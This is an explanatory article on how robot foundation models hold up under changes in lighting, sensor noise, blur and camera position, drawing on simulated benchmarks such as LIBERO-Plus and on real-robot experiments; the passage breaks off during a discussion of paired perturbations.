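# Environmental robustness of robot foundation models and safe deployment near people

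## What does environmental robustness mean for a robot foundation model?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from varied data and can control robots across many tasks. Most of these models take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and output movement commands directly. Environmental robustness is the ability of such a model to keep doing a task successfully and safely when the surroundings or the sensors change, for example when the sun goes down, rain lands on the lens, a camera starts to fail, or someone stands in front of the camera. Older robot software usually had one stage that located the objects and another that planned the motion, and an engineer could inspect what passed between them. A robot foundation model has no such intermediate step to inspect, so a change in the image can directly affect how the arm moves.

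### From camera image to movement

In robotics, a policy is the trained model that chooses a robot's next movements from what it observes. As Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains, one common design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in text, images and information about the robot and outputs a series of actions.

Google announced the first vision-language-action model (VLA), RT-2, in July 2023. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google sent the model a picture from the robot's camera and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The model returned a short string of numbers that specified the gripper's position, its angle, and how far to open or close it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture,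 and the process repeated dozens of times for one task. The smallest version managed about five movements a second, which made the arm jerky, while the ideal is about 50.

Current models use the same loop with richer inputs and outputs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the start-up Physical Intelligence. The model receives images from up to four cameras: one that views the whole workspace (the scene camera), one next to each gripper (the wrist cameras) and, on mobile robots, one at the rear. It also receives proprioception, the robot's own readings of its joint positions. A vision encoder turns the images into tokens, which are lists of numbers like those that language models use for words. A vision-language model with about four billion parameters then processes these tokens together with the instruction and the joint readings. A smaller network, the "action expert",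 uses the result to refine random numbers into 50 consecutive movements in five passes.

Such a series is called an action chunk. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 movements before a new chunk, computed from newer images, replaces it. Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, so one chunk controls the arm for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A heavier arm makes 20 movements a second, so one chunk controls it for 0.75 to 1.25 seconds. If a hand enters the picture just after the cameras have taken their images, it does not affect the arm's movements for about that long, plus the time the model needs to compute.

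Physical Intelligence, one of the leading developers in 2026, opened its newest models to outside companies in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). In November, Google DeepMind released what Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls its most capable VLA, and Nvidia presented GR00T 2. GR00T 2 is a world-action model (WAM), part of a newer family that Wang, Rao and colleagues define in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) by its use of learned video or world dynamics. It simultaneously predicts the video of the next few seconds and the movements that would produce it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026). WAMs still start from camera images, so poor lighting can affect their movements too.

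### Learning from demonstrations

A VLA learns mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint readings and the movements. For RT-2, Google's workers did this more than 130,000 times, with 13 robots, over 17 months. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the recorded movements become as likely as possible given the recorded images. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

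$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\ \mathcal{C}_t)\big]$$

where $o$ stands for the recent images and joint readings, $\mathcal{C}$ for the instruction and any other context, $a$ for the chunk of movements that followed in the recording, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset. The company also includes failed and clumsy attempts in $\mathcal{D}$, with labels for their quality, so that an operator can later request the good kind.

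The average $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is taken only over the recordings. If they contain no fog, the objective does not directly constrain the network's output for a foggy image. The output may still be sensible, because the vision-language part learned from many ordinary pictures before it controlled a robot. But it may also be nonsense, and the training score cannot be used to tell which.

Researchers call this difference between training conditions and conditions in use "distribution shift". In robotics, its effects tend to compound. One slightly wrong movement puts the arm somewhere the demonstrators never took it, so the next image is less like the training data and the next movement is worse. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that when a robot learns from a fixed dataset, errors can accumulate with the square of the length of a rollout (one attempt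 at a task from start to finish). For a robot that practises and corrects itself during training, they accumulate only in proportion to the length.

### What counts as robust

The US standards agency NIST uses an international standard's definition of robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working equally well as circumstances vary. NIST adds that in an unexpected setting the system should also behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people, which is an important requirement for robots with arms.

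A robot policy is environmentally robust over a stated range of conditions if, with the task unchanged, its success rate (the share of rollouts that complete the task) holds up and safety violations stay rare across that range. Calling a robot robust without saying what it is robust to means almost nothing. A safety violation is an event such as excessive force, contact with the wrong object or entry into a forbidden zone, whether or not the task succeeds. A robot can meet one condition and fail the other. It may deliver a cup but hit someone's elbow on the way, or stop in fog without delivering the cup or hurting anyone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls the combination "sustained safe success" and ties any such claim to a particular robot, set of tasks and environment.

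Most published figures measure only whether a robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmarks for generalist robot policies concentrate on this kind of success rather than on repeatability, speed or safety.

Generalising to new tasks is different from environmental robustness, although developers' announcements often conflate them. When Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, the task was new. Nvidia's headline test of GR00T 2 also used new tasks. On 50 tasks the robot had never practised, average success was 40% with no demonstrations and 95% with five, though Nvidia had picked the 50 from tasks on which the model already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. Neither result indicates how the same robot would manage a familiar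 task with a smeared lens. The distinction is not always clear, because a robot that works in an unfamiliar kitchen meets new objects and new lighting together, and a single success rate cannot separate their effects.

Resistance to deliberate attack is also a separate matter, and EU law treats it as one. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, on the part of the AI Act that covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, lists resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults as one duty. It puts protection against poisoned training data and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model fail) under cybersecurity. An attacker searches for a policy's weak spots, so a policy that copes with every kind of weather may still fail on a pattern designed to fool it.

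### The average and the worst case

Guo and colleagues turn robustness into a formula. Let $\omega$ be a disturbance from a set $\Omega$ of possible ones, and $\psi$ the instruction. The robot earns a reward $r_t$ at each moment $t$, and a factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Their sum, $R=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, is the return of one rollout. Write $V_\omega(\pi,\psi)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under disturbance $\omega$, taken over the starting situations and the chance events of a rollout. The robust performance of the policy averages once more, over the disturbances:

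$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi,\psi)=\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}p(\omega)\,V_\omega(\pi,\psi)$$

Here $p(\omega)$ is the probability that the robot meets disturbance $\omega$. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and we ignore $\gamma$, then $V_\omega$ is the success rate under that disturbance.

The worst-case version is older and comes from the study of robust decision processes in reinforcement learning. It replaces the average over disturbances with a minimum:

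$$J^{\text{worst}}(\pi,\psi)=\min_{\omega\in\Omega}V_\omega(\pi,\psi)$$

An invented robot shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time in normal light, 80% in dim light and 20% in fog, and that it meets these conditions 90%, 8% and 2% of the time. The average is

$$0.90\times 90\%+0.08\times 80\%+0.02\times 20\%=87.8\%$$

and the worst case is 20%. The average sits only 2.2 percentage points below the figure for normal light. An owner who watches it has little reason to do anything about the fog, either: raising success in fog from 20% to 65% would add 0.9 points, exactly as much as going from 90% to 91% in normal light.

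The average depends on where the robot operates as well as on its policy. In a harbour with fog 30% of the time and normal light 62% of the time, the same policy would average 68.2%. Benchmarks tend to weight every kind of disturbance equally, as Wang and colleagues do in their robustness average. Equal weights would give the hypothetical robot 63.3%, which doesn't reflect the conditions of any particular place.

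The worst case depends on which conditions $\Omega$ includes. If it includes total darkness, every policy that relies on ordinary cameras scores near zero, so the score no longer separates good policies from bad ones. $\Omega$ therefore needs a boundary, and for a robot in use that boundary is the operating domain, the stated conditions (place, light, weather, people present) in which it is approved to work. Within that domain, the worst case is probably the better guide for anyone who shares a room or a pavement with the robot, because a person who meets it in fog meets a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time. For safety, though, the same calculation has to use the rate of safety violations, and the worst case is then the highest rate in the set.

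### The disturbances

Four kinds of disturbance matter most here.

- **Illumination** covers the brightness, direction and colour of the light, and the shadows it throws.
- **Weather** means rain, fog and snow, which get between the camera and the object or settle on the lens.
- **Sensor noise and faults** include random speckle, dead pixels, blur and shifted colours. They also include bad proprioception, such as a joint sensor that reads a few degrees off.
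- **Occlusion** is anything that hides part of the scene, whether a person, a box, dirt on the glass or the robot's own arm.

Researchers test policies by deliberately imposing such changes, called perturbations. Their lists of perturbations only partly match the four kinds above. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven things: the layout of objects, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, light, background textures and sensor noise. Guo and colleagues use 17 perturbations. Six affect the observations, including dead pixels, motion blur and a rotated image, and others affect the robot's own movements, the surroundings and the instruction. Neither list has a separate category for weather.

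Changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose meet the same definition as fog and dim light, since the task stays the same while the conditions change. They come up constantly in practice, as when someone knocks a tripod or a technician remounts a camera two centimetres to the left. Dimmer light changes nearly every pixel but leaves a mug at the same spot in the image. If the camera moves, the mug is still clearly visible but appears at a different spot, so a policy that has learned to link image positions with arm movements will reach for the wrong place. Similarly, a new starting pose requires the arm to find a path that no demonstrator showed. Liao and colleagues report that policies are usually more sensitive to viewpoint and starting state than to lighting and background. Testing only with changes in light and noise could therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

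### LIBERO, and tests on real robots

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. In one group, for example, the arm must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location and put it on a plate. LIBERO's original purpose was to study lifelong learning, meaning whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can still do the earlier ones. Researchers now use it as a general benchmark for VLAs, usually on four groups of ten tasks.

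LIBERO defines success narrowly. The simulator checks logical statements, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ends the rollout once all are true. The rollout counts as a success even if the arm swept another object aside on the way. The standard version has also become too easy. The six released systems that Wang and colleagues ran on it had average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%. LIBERO-Plus therefore keeps the tasks but perturbs the conditions.

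Simulation lets researchers run many trials under controlled conditions. Wang and colleagues put each policy through 10,030 LIBERO-Plus rollouts in a single run, and repeated the run three times. In simulation, a researcher can also change the light and hold everything else fixed, which is nearly impossible in a laboratory with windows. Real trials are slow, and somebody has to reset the table after each one. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying only object position, table height and camera viewpoint. They note that studies typically use fewer than 15 trials per task. With so few trials, a study can easily miss rare conditions. If fog is present for 2% of a robot's working life, 15 trials at random moments have about a 74% chance of including no fog.

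Even so, Liao and colleagues call real-world testing the gold standard, because simulators still differ from reality in both their images and their physics. For example, a simulated camera in dim light produces the grain of a real one only if a programmer adds it. Real tests also include disturbances that nobody chose. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a large evaluation on physical robots, reports that the lighting could change from day to day and that the cameras drifted out of position over time. It accepts these changes as part of the test, which makes the conditions more realistic but also makes it harder to trace a drop in success to a cause.

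## What do light and sensor noise do to the images a robot receives?

A robot's camera adjusts the brightness, corrects the colours and adds errors before the policy receives an image. A room can therefore get ten times darker with little change in the image, while one extra lamp can change it a lot.

### From the lamp to the pixel values

The light falling on a surface is measured in lux. A well-lit office has about 500 lux and a living room in the evening perhaps 50. Some of this light bounces off the objects on the table and into the lens, which focuses it on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light during the exposure time, usually between a thousandth and a thirtieth of a second. The camera then amplifies the signal by a factor called the gain and converts it to a number. Each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so software estimates the other two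 colours from the neighbouring cells.

An image signal processor, which is a chip or a program in the camera, turns these raw numbers into an ordinary picture. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, write the chain as

$$Y=\mathcal{Q}_n\big(\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{E}(R))))\big)$$

where $R$ is the raw signal and $Y$ the picture that the policy receives. $\mathcal{E}$ scales the brightness, $\mathcal{N}$ adds the sensor's noise and $\mathcal{C}$ changes the colours. This last step includes white balance, which multiplies red, green and blue by different factors so that white paper looks white under a yellowish lamp. $\mathcal{T}$ is a tone curve that lifts the darker values, so a pixel at half the maximum value stands for only about a fifth of the maximum light. $\mathcal{Q}_n$ rounds the result to $n$ bits, usually eight, which gives 256 levels per colour. Many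 systems then compress the pictures, and compression removes fine detail.

Liu and colleagues changed one of these steps at a time in simulation, keeping the scene and the robot fixed. Exposure mattered most, and policies worked only in a limited range around the default setting. Rounding mattered least, and VLAs kept working even with three bits, or eight levels, per colour. A policy can evidently work from a very coarse picture, provided the objects in it aren't so dark that they appear solid black. World-action models were more sensitive than VLAs at every step.

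### Why dim light brings noise or blur

In dimmer light, a camera with a fixed aperture can amplify the signal more, use a longer exposure, or produce a darker image.

Amplification brings noise. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a cell under a perfectly steady lamp still collects a slightly different number each time. The electronics add a small error that doesn't depend on the light. The simulated sensor of Liu and colleagues has both parts. For a signal $x$ between 0 (black) and 1 (full), the variance of the noise is

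$$\sigma^2 = 4\times10^{-4}\,x + 10^{-5}$$

For a mid-grey surface with $x=0.5$, the typical error is 0.014, or 3% of the signal. If the light falls to a sixteenth of its original level, $x$ is 0.031 and the typical error is 0.0047, or 15% of the signal. A gain of 16 restores the original brightness but also multiplies the error to 0.076, so the image has about five times as much grain as before.

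A longer exposure collects more photons, which makes the image less grainy, but it also blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. A wrist camera travelling at 20 centimetres a second moves 2 millimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure and 2 centimetres during a 100-millisecond one, and many objects a robot has to grip are about 2 centimetres in size. A fixed scene camera blurs only what moves, including the arm and any person next to it.

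Camera software can reduce this trade-off but not remove it, according to *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019). Built-in automatic exposure often handles it badly. In robot tests reported in *Generic Camera Attribute Control using Bayesian Optimization* (2018), automatic exposure chose a high gain in dark places, and outdoors the pictures were so noisy that the robot's positioning software failed to start.

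In *E-VLA*, Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how blur affects a policy controlling a small desktop arm with a single camera on its wrist. They lowered the light and lengthened the exposure together. The policy, which had never trained on blurred images, scored 100% on a pick-and-place task with 100-millisecond exposures, 40% with 300 milliseconds and 0% with a full second. Longer exposures also make each image older when it reaches the policy, so part of the loss may come from delay.

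### Glare, hard shadows, flicker and dead pixels

A sensor cell can hold only so much charge. Once it is full, its reading stays at the maximum, and later processing can't recover the lost detail. Glare from a lamp or a shiny pan therefore leaves a blank white patch. Very dark areas all read as zero. Often no single exposure time suits both the bright and dark parts of a scene. *A closed-loop all-electronic pixel-wise adaptive imaging system for high dynamic range video* (2019) shows this with a light bulb, whose filament needs a short exposure while the background needs a long one. The experimental sensor in that work gives each pixel its own exposure, but an ordinary camera uses one for the whole picture. If a bright window is in view, automatic exposure may darken everything else, including the object the robot is reaching for.

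Small, bright light sources cast hard shadows, which create sharp edges in the image where no object has an edge. The arm's own shadow moves with the arm. Exposure and gain affect the whole image, so adjusting them can't remove a shadow.

Many lamps on mains power brighten and dim twice in each cycle of the current, or 100 times a second on a 50 Hz supply and 120 times on a 60 Hz supply. At 50 Hz, an exposure of 10 milliseconds, or a multiple of that, always collects the same amount of light. Other short exposures catch different parts of the cycle, so the brightness changes from one frame to the next, or bands run across the picture if the camera reads its sensor row by row. Webcams usually have a flicker filter that restricts the exposure to lengths that avoid this.

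A dead pixel is a sensor cell that gives the same reading whatever light falls on it. Since software fills in missing colours from neighbouring cells, one bad cell can discolour the pixels around it. Many policies work on shrunken images, in which a single bad cell nearly vanishes, but a dead row or cluster may still be visible.

### An elevenfold drop in light that barely reached the policies

*Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) measured how much of a change in room light remains in the camera images. The robot was an SO-101, a cheap six-joint desktop arm, with one webcam in front of it and another on its wrist. It had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, all recorded at about 500 lux. Two were vision-language-action models (VLAs),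 π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and the much smaller SmolVLA. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are imitation-learning models without a language model.

On 5 November each policy did ten rollouts in normal light, one from each of ten ball positions. The next day Cowling turned off every lamp, screened the windows and repeated the ten rollouts. The light on the workspace averaged 519 lux on the first day and 45 lux on the second.

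| Policy | Successes at 519 lux | Successes at 45 lux |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 |

The overall change was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19. A collapse is therefore unlikely, but a moderate loss is plausible. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the true drop is 20 points or more, and a 19% probability that it is 10 points or more. Failed grips rose from 6 to 10, which may well be due to chance.

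It would be easy to conclude that these policies tolerate the dark. Cowling's measurements of the recorded images point to a different explanation.

| Image measure | Front: training | Front: normal | Front: low | Wrist: training | Wrist: normal | Wrist: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness (0–255) | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Contrast | 24.8 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 40.3 | 34.3 | 31.6 |
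| Sharpness, adjusted for brightness | 14.8 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 185 | 133 | 134 |
| Colour saturation | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Mean brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Pixel values are not proportional to light, because of the tone curve, so Cowling converted them with the usual exponent of 2.2. The images then contained about 7% and 38% less light, although the light at the two cameras had fallen 10.7-fold and 10.2-fold. The same exponent gives a rough idea of what the front camera would have delivered with fixed settings:

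$$161.3\times\left(\tfrac{1}{10.7}\right)^{1/2.2}\approx 55$$

The actual figure was 155.9. Both cameras were in automatic exposure and automatic white balance mode, which most likely explains the difference. The policies never received dark images, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would cope with them. The experiment also didn't test automatic exposure directly, because Cowling did not lock the exposure for comparison and read the camera settings only after the rollouts. The colour and direction of the light also differed between the two conditions, since one day used lamps and open windows and the other used screened daylight.

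The compensation seems to have done little harm to the images. Adjusted sharpness on the wrist camera was the same in both conditions, so there is no sign of extra blur, and the frame rate hardly fell. Extra grain is possible, but Cowling could not measure it because video compression had removed most of the grain from the recordings. The policies received live, uncompressed frames. If they were trained on compressed video, as is common with this kind of robot software, their training images were smoother than the live frames, regardless of the light.

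Cowling matched the normal condition to the training recordings in lux, but its front images were warmer and 47% more saturated than the training images. The low-light images matched the training colours almost exactly. Cowling therefore recommends comparing the images themselves with the training data, and locking the exposure at its training value when testing how robust the policy is. The front camera's flicker filter was set to 60 Hz, although the local mains runs at 50 Hz. Cowling advises against changing such a setting between recording and testing, because even correcting a mistake can shift the images.

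The robot as a whole coped with a much darker room, which may be enough for someone who just wants the ball in the basket. However, it can do this only while the camera has room to increase its exposure time and gain.

### When the camera does not compensate

The *E-VLA* experiments nearly provide the missing locked-camera test. Zhai and colleagues fixed the gain, set the exposure to 10 milliseconds, and used an SO100 arm, which is closely related to Cowling's. They trained one policy on demonstrations at 200, 100, 75 and 40 lux, and another on only the 200 lux demonstrations. Both policies used ordinary images from the wrist camera. The scores below measure how well each policy picked up an object and placed it in a cup from ten test positions, with partial credit for the pick alone.

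| Light in the test | Trained at 40–200 lux | Trained at 200 lux only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 100% | 100% |
| 75 lux | 100% | 65% |
| 40 lux | 80% | 30% |
| 30 lux | 35% | 0% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 0% |

At 40 lux, slightly darker than Cowling's room, the score of the policy trained only in normal light had fallen to 30%. These lux values don't carry over to other robots, because this camera had such low gain that even at 200 lux the average brightness was about 60 out of 255. At 25 lux and below, the images were almost entirely black. Two programs that brighten dark photographs raised the first policy's score at 30 lux from 35% to 75% and 80%, but at 20 lux neither raised it above 10%, because the images held hardly any information.

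In another test on a real robot, Liu and colleagues changed the image processing but not the policy, a fine-tuned π0.5 that they ran on four tasks with two arms. With constant processing settings, average success was 76.5% in normal light and 0% in low light. They then merged six consecutive raw frames to reduce noise and added a small network that sets the brightness, white balance and tone curve for each image. With these changes, the same policy reached 75.0% in normal light and 66.5% in low light. So the raw data from the dim room still held most of what the policy needed, and the fixed processing had made it unusable. An ordinary webcam in automatic mode would probably perform better than the fixed settings but worse than the network in low light.

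### Other robots in dim and badly lit rooms

In other real-robot tests from 2026, success rates fell by between a few percentage points and almost nine-tenths of their baseline value. The tests used different cameras, tasks and kinds of darkness, so their results can't be compared directly.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, cut the light from about 300 to 27 lux, as measured with a phone app. Their policy, DAMI, went from 49 successes in 50 trials (98%) to 46 (92%). All three extra failures came from one task, sweeping a cylinder past a line, which fell from ten successes in ten trials to seven. With so few trials, that drop may be chance. DAMI works from point clouds, sets of points in three-dimensional space that describe the shapes in front of the robot. The depth camera that produced them measures distance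 with infrared light and has its own projector, so the brightness of the room should matter less to DAMI. The result is therefore weak evidence about policies that rely on colour images. For comparison, rotating the camera by about 13 degrees cut DAMI's success rate to 22%.

π0.5 did work from colour images when Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, turned off the room light. Over ten tasks with 30 trials each, average success fell from 32.7% to 26.3% for a version trained on real demonstrations, and from 41.7% to 37.3% for one that had also trained on simulated scenes. A fine-tuned VLA in *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) lost more in low light, 18.75 points, and ended at 40.0%.

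The largest of these losses, including one under added light, appear in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies CAIP, a vision encoder, which is the part of a policy that processes the images. The robot had two arms with five-fingered hands and three colour cameras, and all its demonstrations were recorded under standard lighting. In one test the researchers dimmed the usual lights, and in another they added a bulb above the scene, which cast shadows across the workspace. They ran three tasks with 12 trials each and apparently gave partial credit, since a score such as 93.75% is not a whole number of successes out of 12.

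| Policy with CAIP | Standard light | Added bulb | Dimmed light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 75.00% | 25.00% | 33.33% |
| Dispense soap | 100.00% | 93.75% | 75.00% |
| Fold shorts | 68.75% | 35.42% | 20.83% |
| Average | 81.25% | 51.39% | 43.06% |

Adding a lamp lowered the first encoder's average by nearly 30 points. Sharma and colleagues also tested MVP, an older encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. MVP's average fell from 52.08% to 17.36% in dimmer light and to 5.56% with the added lamp, even though the lamp made the scene brighter. This pattern fits the limits of exposure control, which can make up for an evenly darker room but not for new shadows and highlights. The same lamp also affected the two encoders very differently, so the camera is only part of the explanation.

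### Why simulated light can give a different picture

Most simulated tests change the lamps in the scene or alter the rendered image, then pass the result to the policy without simulating automatic exposure. Cowling suggests that this may be one reason lighting changes reduce performance more in some simulated benchmarks than on real robots.

Cowling's test on a real robot and Liu and colleagues' test on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark, can be compared roughly in stops, the photographer's unit, where each stop down halves the light. Cowling's drop from 519 to 45 lux is about 3.5 stops, and Liu and colleagues' "low light" setting covers 2.5 to 4 stops. In the simulated low light, with fixed processing, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.75% to 59.55%. On Cowling's robot, it succeeded in seven of ten rollouts at both light levels. The tasks and training differ, and ten rollouts are few, but the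 gap is in the direction one would expect if a real camera compensates for low light and a simulated one doesn't.

Simulation can also make a robot's task look too easy, because simulated images may lack both grain and motion blur. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) points out that artificial changes of exposure leave out the motion blur that a longer exposure causes. Flicker and glare are also missing unless someone programs them in.

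Better simulated cameras have limits too. LIBERO's simulator outputs only processed eight-bit images, so Liu and colleagues had to reverse the tone curve to approximate a raw signal before adding noise. This couldn't recover detail the simulator had already lost in the brightest areas. Light levels also don't transfer between simulators. To make scenes look about equally dark, they lowered the light by 4 to 5.5 stops in LIBERO and by 8.5 to 9 stops in RoboTwin, which handles indirect light and tone differently. At the midpoints of these ranges, "extremely low light" means a reduction about 16 times greater in RoboTwin than in LIBERO.

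## How much do policies lose when lighting, noise or background changes in simulation?

Most published figures on changed light, noise and backgrounds come from simulation, above all from LIBERO-Plus, although simulation leaves out much of what a real camera does. Across the ten models that Fei and colleagues first tested in 2025, success fell by an average of 30 percentage points under changed light, 40 with noise and 62 with a moved camera. Several models from 2026 lose almost nothing when the simulated light changes. However, LIBERO-Plus does not test darkness separately, and moved cameras are still a serious problem.

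### What LIBERO-Plus changes

Fei and colleagues started from LIBERO's 40 standard evaluation tasks and generated 2,000 variants for each of seven kinds of perturbation. They ran existing models on these 14,000 variants, discarded the ones that all or most models solved, balanced the subtypes and kept 10,030. A policy normally gets one attempt at each.

The light variants change the light's colour, its direction, the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces, or whether objects cast shadows. Lower colour values also dim the scene, but there is no separate brightness setting.

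The "sensor noise" variants filter the image with motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog, or the distortion of looking through patterned glass, each at five strengths. The name is slightly misleading, because none of these filters adds the grain or dead pixels of a real sensor. The background variants change the textures of the walls, the floor or the table, drawing from a collection of 950.

The camera variants affect only the scene camera, and they pull it back to as much as twice its normal distance, swing it around the scene, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. Other variants change the arm's starting pose by 0.1 to 0.5 radians (about 6 to 29 degrees) across all its joints combined. The last two kinds of variant change the layout of the objects and the wording of the instruction.

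### What the 2025 models lost

The table shows success rates in per cent for eight of the ten models on the original 14,000 variants. OpenVLA is an open VLA with about seven billion parameters. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that also uses the wrist camera and predicts a whole action chunk in one pass. π0 and π0-fast are predecessors of π0.5.

| Model | Unperturbed | Light | Background | Noise | Moved camera | New starting pose |
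|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 41.1 |
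| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| Average loss, all ten models (points) | | 30 | 23 | 40 | 62 | 60 |

Each of the ten models lost the most from either a moved camera or a new starting pose. Losses from changed light and noise varied widely between models. OpenVLA lost 72 points under changed light, while a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four task groups together lost only 6. UniVLA lost 36 points to light and 70 to noise, and π0 lost about 15 to each.

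Success under changed lighting also differs between tasks, which a single score doesn't show. On the final benchmark, UniVLA solved 96.6% of the light variants in LIBERO's "spatial" group, where the arm must pick an object by its location, but 25.6% in the "object" group.

Fei and colleagues examined failed rollouts and found that light from a new direction cast shadows that made the policy mislocate the target. Blur had a similar effect. In such cases the arm reaches for the wrong place instead of stopping.

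Scores on the 14,000 variants are not directly comparable with scores on the final 10,030. Under lighting changes, NORA scored 31.0% on the larger set and 45.7% on the final one, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 85.8% and 88.7%. Most newer papers compare their models with the final scores.

### The wrist camera

Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black ones to find out why some models lost only about ten points when the lighting changed. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was blacked out, which confirms that these models rely on their cameras. When only the scene camera was blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts.

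They conclude that the wrist camera protects a policy against changes in light. They argue that its close view of the object and the gripper stays fairly stable when the light changes, while the view of the whole scene does not.

The tests with black images show that the wrist camera alone is enough for many rollouts. They probably understate its value, since no model had trained with one camera dark. But they don't show that the wrist image changes less than the scene image when the light changes, and in Cowling's dim room the wrist image darkened more than the front one.

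The versions of OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera allow a more direct comparison. Without the wrist camera, the model lost 27 points instead of 11 when the lighting changed, 44 instead of 20 with noise, and 79 instead of 37 when the scene camera was moved. The wrist camera didn't help when the background changed, and the version with it lost more when the starting pose changed.

On the final benchmark, the version with both wrist and scene cameras solved 88.7% of the light variants, and the version with only the scene camera solved 76.8%. Most of this gap comes from the "long" group, whose tasks have several steps and where the scores were 89.4% and 46.0%. Without that group, the gap falls from 12 points to about 2, and in the "object" group the version without a wrist camera did better. The wrist camera may therefore matter most in long tasks, where an early error can make all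 the later steps fail.

These results suggest that robots with only a scene camera are at higher risk in changing light. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA have only this view, and they lost 72, 57 and 50 points when the lighting changed. The missing camera cannot explain all of the loss, because the scene-camera version of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned OpenVLA with the same single view, lost only 27 points. In this case, how the model was fine-tuned evidently matters at least as much as the missing camera.

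### Two disturbances at once

In real rooms, disturbances often occur together. Dimmer light, for example, can lead to a longer camera exposure, which increases motion blur. LIBERO-Plus tests one kind of perturbation at a time, so Fei and colleagues ran a separate experiment with pairs of perturbations.

To tell whether two disturbances make each other worse, we need to know what would happen if they did not interact. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time in normal conditions and 76.7% with noise, so noise leaves 79% of its successes intact. If noise leaves the same share intact when the light has also changed, the joint success rate is 79% of 85.8%. In general, if $s_0$ is the clean success rate and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the rates under each disturbance alone, the prediction is

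$$s_{ij}=\frac{s_i\,s_j}{s_0}=\frac{0.858\times0.767}{0.971}\approx 68\%$$

Fei and colleagues express any departure from this prediction as a covariance, calculated over the successful rollouts. With $s_{ij}$ now standing for the measured joint rate, their definition simplifies to

$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}\,s_0-s_i\,s_j}{(s_0+s_i+s_j+s_{ij})^2}$$

This is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative when the pair is harder than predicted.

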